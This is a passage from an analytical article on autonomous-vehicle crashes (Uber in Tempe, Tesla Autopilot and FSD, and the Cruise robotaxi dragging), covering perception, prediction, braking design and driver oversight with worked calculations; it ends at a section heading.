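The label "other" caused a further problem. Uber assigned no goal to unknown objects, since nobody can say where they typically go. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A pedestrian labelled "other" who was walking towards the car's lane therefore didn't count as an obstacle until she reached it.

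Lost history only partly explains the failure. The software kept the label "bicycle" for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so it had some history to use, but it still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it assumed for a bicycle than to Herzberg's measured sideways movement. A correct label might not have fixed the prediction either, because Uber had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from measured speed, but only if it detected the person continuously and kept the label "pedestrian".

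A much cruder rule that extended Herzberg's path in a straight line could have predicted the conflict almost four seconds before impact, provided that the software kept her earlier positions. Judging by the NTSB's positions and lane widths, she walked about 3 metres between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, or roughly 1.8 metres per second. She was then at the edge of the left through lane, which was 4.1 metres wide. At a constant speed she would have crossed it in 2.3 seconds and entered the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. In the recorded data, she is first partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. The positions are approximate, but the result doesn't depend on much precision.

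When Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, the software had just changed her label back to "other", so it treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right. This was the wrong side, because she was walking from left to right. The plan remained valid for two more data points. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software labelled her a bicycle again. It had no history for the new label, but this time it assigned her a goal and predicted that she would be fully in the car's path. The software registered an emergency only then, when there was no longer room to steer around her.

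### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so its limit determined how quickly the brakes could build up force.

In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, during which it was supposed to check whether the hazard was real and look for another path while the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable in principle. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars while they were driving themselves, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although NTSB doesn't attribute these crashes to false braking. The design's weakness was that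 no alert sounded when the second began, so an operator who hadn't noticed the hazard had no way of knowing that the software was holding back the brakes and she might need to take over.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked up to the two limits when that could prevent the collision. When it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

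The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car slowed from 45 to 39 miles per hour before the collision, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

### Distance left and distance needed

A short calculation shows when the car could still have stopped. If the brakes work at full force immediately, a car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ stops within

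$$d_{\text{full}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Police tests found that this car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². Uber's software had to keep to its own limits, with $a$ = 7 m/s² and a jerk $j$ of 5 m/s³. It therefore needed $t_1 = a/j$ = 1.4 seconds just to reach its maximum deceleration, and the stopping distance becomes

$$d_{\text{Uber}} = v t_1 - \frac{j t_1^3}{6} + \frac{(v - j t_1^2/2)^2}{2a}$$

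The first two terms give the distance the car covers while braking builds up, and the last gives the distance it covers afterwards. The NTSB reports the distance to impact or to Herzberg for the first two rows below. The other distances are estimates that assume the speed changed at a constant rate between recorded values. The calculation leaves out brake delay and driver reaction time.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance left (m) | Needed with full braking (m) | Needed within Uber's limits (m) |
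|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 107 | 22 | 41 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 74 | 22 | 42 |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | 50 | 22 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 | 21 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 | 21 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 4 | 18 | 36 |

To stop the car within the braking limit Uber had set, the software had to start braking about 2.2 seconds or more before impact. At that point it was predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane, and it did not detect the emergency until a full second later.

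Stronger braking might still have saved Herzberg. In theory, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car just short of her. Real brakes take a moment to respond, and with a delay of 0.2 seconds the car would have hit her at roughly 14 miles per hour. If Uber had removed the suppression but kept its braking limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour instead of the actual 39, because the jerk limit left too little time for the brakes to build up force.

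The NTSB's estimate of how late an attentive driver could have braked is more cautious, at about 2 seconds before impact. The NTSB apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at constant speed, so the true limit was later. But a driver also needs time to notice a hazard and react, so the NTSB's figure is a reasonable basis for judging the operator.

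Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. In those 17, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore seems to come from what each system did after detecting the danger. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

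This system was off on the night of the crash because Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. They did this because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Those were real engineering problems, but Uber removed a safeguard without replacing all its capabilities.

### What failed: the classifier, the rules and the people

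The perception software had nearly six seconds of sensor data on a woman with a bicycle but never settled on a label for her, which was an obvious error. The classifier was probably learned, since that was normal practice, but NTSB describes only its outputs, not how Uber built it. NTSB's explanation of the error is also slightly unclear. In one passage, it attributes the missing "pedestrian" label partly to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. If the first passage is right, the system's design contributed even to the wrong label.

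Other parts of the software then made recovery much harder. Uber's explicit design rules discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed, treated unknown objects as stationary, suppressed braking, and forbade hard braking that would only soften a crash. Unstable labels are a normal problem for a classifier, and a tracker that kept Herzberg's positions could have handled many of the changes. With a perfect classifier, several of these rules would have been harmless in this crash, which may be why their danger was easy to miss.

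The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB analysed video from inside the car and found that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she kept the phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no activity at the time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

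Uber had done little to guard against inattention of this kind. Research on automation has long found that people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. In autumn 2017 Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. They retrained nine and dismissed nine.

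Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. The NTSB described this as an inadequate safety culture, meaning that the organisation's habits and values did not lead it to look for and control risks.

Several of these failures were probably necessary for the death. If the system had classified the pedestrian correctly and consistently, it might have produced a usable prediction of her path. Earlier or harder braking could have avoided the crash or reduced the impact, and an attentive operator would likely have had time to act. The case is therefore poor evidence for blaming only the AI or only the human.

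### Probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

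That statement omits the software's errors. NTSB reasoned that a system under development will fail, so the company testing it must arrange other safeguards to catch the failures. This reasoning makes sense for preventing deaths during testing, but the statement is a poor guide to what went wrong inside the car. NTSB covered the car's failures in its separate findings, where it criticised Uber for failing to manage the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path, and concluded that the braking design increased the risk.

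The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a changed system. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber removed the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With these braking rules and the old maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 miles per hour, even without recognising the emergency any earlier. Uber also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

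The company put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department and began building a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four to five years.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers knew well. The new version also contained other changes, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of each one. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile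 loop, whereas it had originally added the suppression to cars that drove at up to 45.

### Whether this was a rare input

The software's designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but this was not a rare input, since people cross roads that way all the time. Operators told NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving, although NTSB wrote "occasionally" elsewhere in its report. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for such encounters. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so an event that happened once in a thousand runs would have occurred about 50 times.

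The designers could also have learned of the danger from national statistics. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable". These figures show that such crossings are dangerous, but they don't measure how often a car encounters one. A company deciding what its software must handle needs to consider both the danger and the frequency.

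The details of the scene were less common. Herzberg was walking beside a bicycle, side-on to the car, at night and in dark clothes. Training data may well contain many pedestrians and many cyclists but few people pushing a bicycle across a road, which could explain why the labels kept changing. This is a guess, because there is no public information about how often such scenes appeared in Uber's training data.

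Rarity is a much weaker explanation for what happened next. The software needed to predict that something moving across the road would keep crossing, whether it was a person, a bicycle or an unknown object. More photographs of people pushing bicycles might have corrected the label, but the software would still have discarded the tracking history of the next object whose label kept changing.

It is less clear why 50,000 runs had not exposed the problem. Perhaps the software usually kept the label "pedestrian" for someone on foot and could then predict a crossing from the person's speed, or perhaps operators usually intervened. The NTSB's report doesn't describe how the earlier encounters went. The crash record would also have given little warning. Uber's cars had hit something in only two of the 37 earlier incidents, once a bent post at the edge of a bicycle lane and once a parked car after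 the operator had taken over.

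## Driver assistance: stationary obstacles, poor visibility and false braking

In a car with driver assistance, the customer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, as the paid operator was in the Tempe car. Much of the public record on such systems concerns Tesla. Its Autopilot, released in 2015, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets. Both are Level 2 systems.

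### Missed obstacles and false alarms

Uber suppressed braking for a second because its engineers feared false alarms. Any system that brakes by itself involves a similar choice. Suppose the software gives everything ahead of the car a danger score and brakes when the score passes a threshold. Harmless things, such as shadows and overhead signs, score 0 on average, and real obstacles score 4. Both sets of scores vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A fleet then meets 10 million harmless things and 100 real obstacles:

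| Braking threshold | Obstacles missed | False braking events | Share of braking that is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 227,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 3 | 16 | 13,500 | 1 in 160 |
| 4 | 50 | 317 | 1 in 7 |

If $p$ is the share of things ahead that are real obstacles, $H$ the share of obstacles that trigger the brakes and $F$ the share of harmless things that do, the last column is

$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

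At a threshold of 3, the software brakes for only 0.135% of harmless things, but real obstacles are so rare that nearly all its braking is still unnecessary.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need sensors or models that separate the two groups better. If obstacles scored 6 on average, a threshold of 4 would miss 2 of them instead of 50, with no extra false braking. Fog and glare can lower obstacles' scores. If the average fell to 2, the same threshold would miss 98.

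The numbers are invented, but they show why a designer of driver assistance might choose a high threshold. Customers notice false braking immediately, and it may cause a rear-end collision, whereas the driver is supposed to deal with whatever the software misses. The design's safety therefore depends on the driver doing so.

### Williston, Delray Beach and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour without braking, and its driver died. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path. According to NHTSA's reconstruction, reported by Electrek, the driver should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven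 seconds.

Nearly three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a semitrailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The driver, who also died, had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash. This time the vision system picked up the semitrailer, but the NTSB found that the system did not consistently detect and track it as a threat. The car did not warn the driver or brake.

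The crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 began with a steering error. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a Model X was following another vehicle at about 65 miles per hour towards where an exit lane splits off to the left. The paved triangle between the lanes, called a gore, is not meant for traffic and ends at a concrete barrier. Autopilot began to steer left towards the gore 5.9 seconds before impact. NTSB attributes the error to limitations of the software that processed the camera images.

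Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore. The system no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 62 miles per hour towards the 75 the driver had set. The car was travelling at 71 when it hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, because Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect such an object, which NHTSA did not require.

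The car was 114 metres from the cushion when it began to accelerate, which left enough room to stop. At the deceleration police measured in Tempe, it needed about 43 metres, or 84 if the driver took 1.5 seconds to react. The driver did not brake or steer, and the NTSB thinks he was probably playing a game on his phone. Another crash had wrecked the cushion 11 days before, and he would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired it in time.

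Crossing lorries and barriers at motorway exits are ordinary obstacles. The steering error may well have started in a learned component, since camera processing usually relies on one, but the failure to brake also resulted from a decision about which obstacles the system had to handle. The NTSB's probable cause statement listed Autopilot's steering before the driver's inattention. Its statement on the Tempe crash did not mention the software's errors.

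### NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and reported in January 2017 that it had found no defect. Electrek quotes the agency's conclusion that such systems need the driver's full attention and that Tesla had given owners information about the limitations. NHTSA investigated Autopilot again in 2021 because, it said, Teslas using the system kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes.

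NHTSA investigators analysed 956 Tesla crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. They set aside 489 because they had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, they found that the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the collision. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally disengaged Autopilot's steering. In the other 145, the car left the road when grip was poor.

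The 956 crashes involved 29 deaths, but the more relevant number is the 14 deaths that NHTSA linked to Autopilot, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. Neither count is a crash rate, which would require the miles driven on Autopilot and a comparison with similar driving.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot for a software update, accepting that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, as having received the update. That figure does not measure whether drivers then paid more attention. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024 to examine whether the remedy was adequate, but appears not to have published a result by late 2026.

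### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla began to remove radar from its driver assistance in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the reasons given by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk: vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and people also drive with eyes and a neural network. Tesla added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when poor visibility impairs the cameras and alert the driver.

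NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 over four crashes in reduced visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the number had risen to nine by 18 March 2026, when the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. One of the nine was fatal and two caused injuries. Just Auto reported that NHTSA was considering six more. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

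In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

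In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA described glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", so they are hardly rare inputs. The agency asked how many examples of each were in the data used to train and test the degradation detector, which suggests that at least part of the detector is learned. The detector is a practical case of the approach that Koopman accepts, in which a car recognises what it can't handle, but the detector itself can fail to detect fog.

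A correct detection also helps only if the driver notices the alert. NHTSA asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", though the title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026, and the agency does not appear to have announced an outcome by late November.

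NHTSA has been separately investigating traffic violations under FSD, most of them at intersections, since October 2025. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where federal records listed Tesla's system as engaged. The records are redacted, which limits what the public can learn about the causes.

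### Complaints of unexpected braking

Tesla owners have also complained about the opposite error, in which the car brakes at highway speed for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 such complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. By May of that year, NHTSA (2022) had 758. When the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, it listed 1,182 affected cars from its own complaints and about 25,900 after combining all sources and removing duplicates. The larger figure is just under 4% of the 695,000 cars covered, although publicity about the problem encouraged people to report it.

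According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a typical complaint described a car slowing by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. These figures correspond to decelerations between 1.5 m/s², which is moderate braking, and nearly 9 m/s², which is an emergency stop. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Investigators identified no collisions, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case without requiring action because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that it had not ruled out a defect.

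False braking can be dangerous because a following driver may not react in time. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes cars that had come to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. These crashes would be much stronger evidence of danger than the complaints if the system had stopped the cars for no reason, but Autopilot being active does not show that it did.

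NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This fits the idea that removing radar made harmless and dangerous scenes harder to tell apart, which would increase both false braking and missed hazards. Another possible explanation is that the new software needed tuning, and Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected braking in early 2022.

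A developer can reduce false braking by improving the model or by raising the threshold for braking, but a higher threshold also makes the system miss more real hazards. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including the effect on missed detections. The answer would show whether the smoother ride came with more missed hazards. Complaint counts can't show this, because drivers can't notice a hazard alert that the software never raised.

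### The driver as a safeguard

Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. Before first using automatic steering, a driver must accept a notice about watching the road, holding the wheel and being ready to take over. The 2017 Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. On this view, a driver who plays a phone game has misused a product that came with clear instructions.

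A better system doesn't always make the car safer, because people monitor a system less well as its failures become rarer. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99% of these errors, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. If the system improves to one error per 10,000 miles, someone who drives 30 miles a day sees an error about once a year and relaxes. If that driver now catches only 90% of errors, one still gets through every 100,000 miles, so the car is no safer. The percentages are hypothetical, and a smaller loss of attention would preserve some of the benefit.

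Crash records show that such lapses happen. During about 37 minutes on Autopilot before the Williston crash, the car issued 13 alerts because it did not detect the driver's hands, and he took 16 seconds on average to respond. NHTSA's 211 frontal collisions are broader evidence, because an attentive driver would have had time to act in each one. These collisions don't show how often drivers fail to intervene, because the count excludes cases where the driver prevented a crash.

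Better driver monitoring could help, but Autopilot's was weak. It inferred attention from slight turning force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. In the version that NTSB examined, the first visual warning came only after the system had detected no hands on the wheel for a period. If the driver ignored the warning, the car kept going for another 30 seconds, or about a kilometre at 75 miles per hour, before it began to stop.

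In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla to detect driver inattention more effectively and to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. By 2020 the NTSB classed Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with a central divider and no cross-traffic, but drivers could turn it on wherever the car detected lane markings. The NTSB concluded that use outside the intended conditions was foreseeable and that crashes would continue unless Tesla prevented such use. It also called NHTSA's approach to oversight "misguided" because the agency waited for problems to occur before acting.

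By the end of its Autopilot investigation in 2024, NHTSA's view had changed considerably since 2017. It described a "weak driver engagement system", according to Engadget, and a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, according to InsideEVs. Tesla's argument about driver responsibility doesn't answer this criticism, because a driver can be legally responsible and still be a poor safeguard.

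Tesla's publicity also weakens its warnings. NHTSA asked the company to justify statements including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's reply to a user who asked about texting while FSD was driving: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

Tesla also argues that its data will make rare failures rarer. It has said that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". That is about 75 billion miles a year, far more than any test programme covers. In Koopman's hypothetical world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the fleet would meet about half of them in a year, and fixing all of those would roughly halve the rate of surprises. This is a real advantage, and would be a larger one if each fix also covered related situations, but it falls well short of Tesla's claim.

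Tesla must also find the useful moments in the driving data it collects. NHTSA reported that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. A near miss in fog would presumably be even harder to find, because there is no impact to mark when it happened.

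## The Cruise crash of 2023: a wrong picture of what had been hit

After a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it. The robotaxi's software had to decide whether to move the car, a decision that a person at the wheel can make in a car with driver assistance.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with the CPUC in a single document (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline.

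### Two collisions and a dragging

At about 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, which threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and then fled.

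| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands 6.55 metres ahead of the robotaxi | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
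| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites press reports that her settlement was between $8 million and $12 million.

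### How a frontal collision became a side impact

When a Cruise car detected a collision, its software estimated the severity, based partly on what the car had hit and on which side. The software then chose a response, such as staying in place or pulling out of traffic.

In this crash, the woman's position mattered, not how the software classified her. Uber's software in Tempe had ignored unknown objects outside the car's path, but Cruise's collision software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person on the road without a vehicle around them. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable classification of the woman did not contribute to the pullover.

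To locate the impact, the software used the tracker's latest data on nearby objects. That data depended on lidar, which could detect very little of the woman because she was lying so close to the front of the car. Only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was still in view. The recorded track did not match her real position, and the software placed her beside the car. It therefore classified the collision as a less severe side impact and directed the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

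The robotaxi had stopped in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed put despite the wrong diagnosis.

The car's sensors had recorded better evidence of what it had hit. The tracker had followed the woman for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, and a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It also had no way to retain the information that a person had just disappeared from tracking a few feet away and was probably still there. Koopman infers that the training data contained no images of legs sticking out from under the car, which is plausible, but Cruise has not published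 what the data contained.

The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software interpreted this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and brought the car to its final stop for that reason, not in response to her. The manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the parts apparently worked as designed. It describes the model that predicted other road users' movements as deep learning. The choice of manoeuvre for each type of collision looks more like a hand-written rule than a learned one, but the redactions make it impossible to be sure.

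### When pulling over is not the safe choice

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stop that a Level 4 car makes when it cannot continue. Koopman points out that, despite the name, SAE International's definition doesn't require the risk to be the lowest possible. The definition also doesn't specify where the car should stop.

Leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible, because a stationary car may cause another collision or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking ambulances. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced Cruise's design, although the unredacted text doesn't confirm it.

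The benefit of moving depends on what is around and under the car. Let $q$ be the probability that a person is trapped, $D$ the harm from moving in that case, and $S$ the expected harm from waiting until a remote helper has looked. If moving is otherwise harmless, it is the better choice only when

$$qD < S, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{S}{D}$$

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as the expected harm from blocking a city lane for a little longer, the car should move only when the chance of a trapped person is below 1 in 1,000. The ratio is made up, but a car that has just hit a presumed person and can't locate that person is nowhere near that sure no one is trapped. As far as the public text shows, Cruise's software settled on one diagnosis and acted on it without weighing this uncertainty.

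The robotaxi started moving again about 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the dragging had already begun. One of them later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". If the car had waited ten seconds, the staff would have had a chance to keep it stopped. Koopman adds that a safety driver in the car could probably have prevented the dragging.

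### One collision per 10 million to 100 million miles

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November 2023, under NHTSA number 23E-086. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. The company estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

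Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total before the crash, according to a company figure in the Quinn Emanuel report, which does not say how many of those miles were driverless. Even if all of them were, the crash came after about half the distance at the low end of Cruise's estimate and a twentieth of the distance at the high end. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is

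$$1 - e^{-5/10} \approx 39\% \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - e^{-5/100} \approx 5\%$$

The low end therefore fits Cruise's experience better, although one crash is very little evidence about a rate. Fewer driverless miles would make both percentages smaller.

The day after the crash, safety staff and engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". That may be right per mile, but for a fleet that drove the 200 million driverless miles Waymo has reported, the expected number of such collisions would be between 2 and 20. Koopman also notes that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles, so an event can be rare per mile and still matter a great deal. The estimate covers only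 one defect, and if the tail is heavy, there would be many others.

Cruise said the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had had the updated software. This was the company's own account, as was Uber's replay of the Tempe crash. The recall also dealt only with what the car does after a collision.

### Whether the first impact was unavoidable

In its statement on the two reports, Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

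Exponent's own figures make the first of these claims hard to accept. It calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, a figure that includes the delay in the brakes. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react to that collision and still stop in time. The robotaxi did not slow down in that period. The recall report says it "braked aggressively", but it had slowed by only 0.5 miles per hour when it hit her.

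The comparison with a human driver is stronger. Exponent assumes people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds might barely have stopped in time, but most drivers would not have. Some might not have seen that collision because of glare or their own car's roof pillar. But Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, sometimes judging the robotaxi as a machine with fast reactions and sometimes as a person. Companies promote self-driving cars partly on their superior sensors and reaction times, so it is fair to ask how much those advantages helped here.

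Koopman also identifies earlier chances to reduce the danger:

- The robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its own lane, because its learned prediction model expected her to be clear in time.
- The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's, but did not consider that the two might collide with each other.
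- The robotaxi began to accelerate gently again about 1.5 seconds before impact, after the Nissan had already hit her.

Koopman thinks the first of these appears inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to exercise due care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The law also allows "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so a violation isn't certain. If the robotaxi had held 13.5 miles per hour after the woman left its lane, the recorded speeds suggest it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed, twice the actual distance. It could then have stopped before reaching her, even with the same half-second delay before braking.

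Cruise employees called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" in internal discussions. The exact sequence was unusual, but the car only needed to slow down near a person standing in traffic, or after a collision in the next lane. Neither response required predicting that a pedestrian would fly over another car.

### What Cruise told regulators

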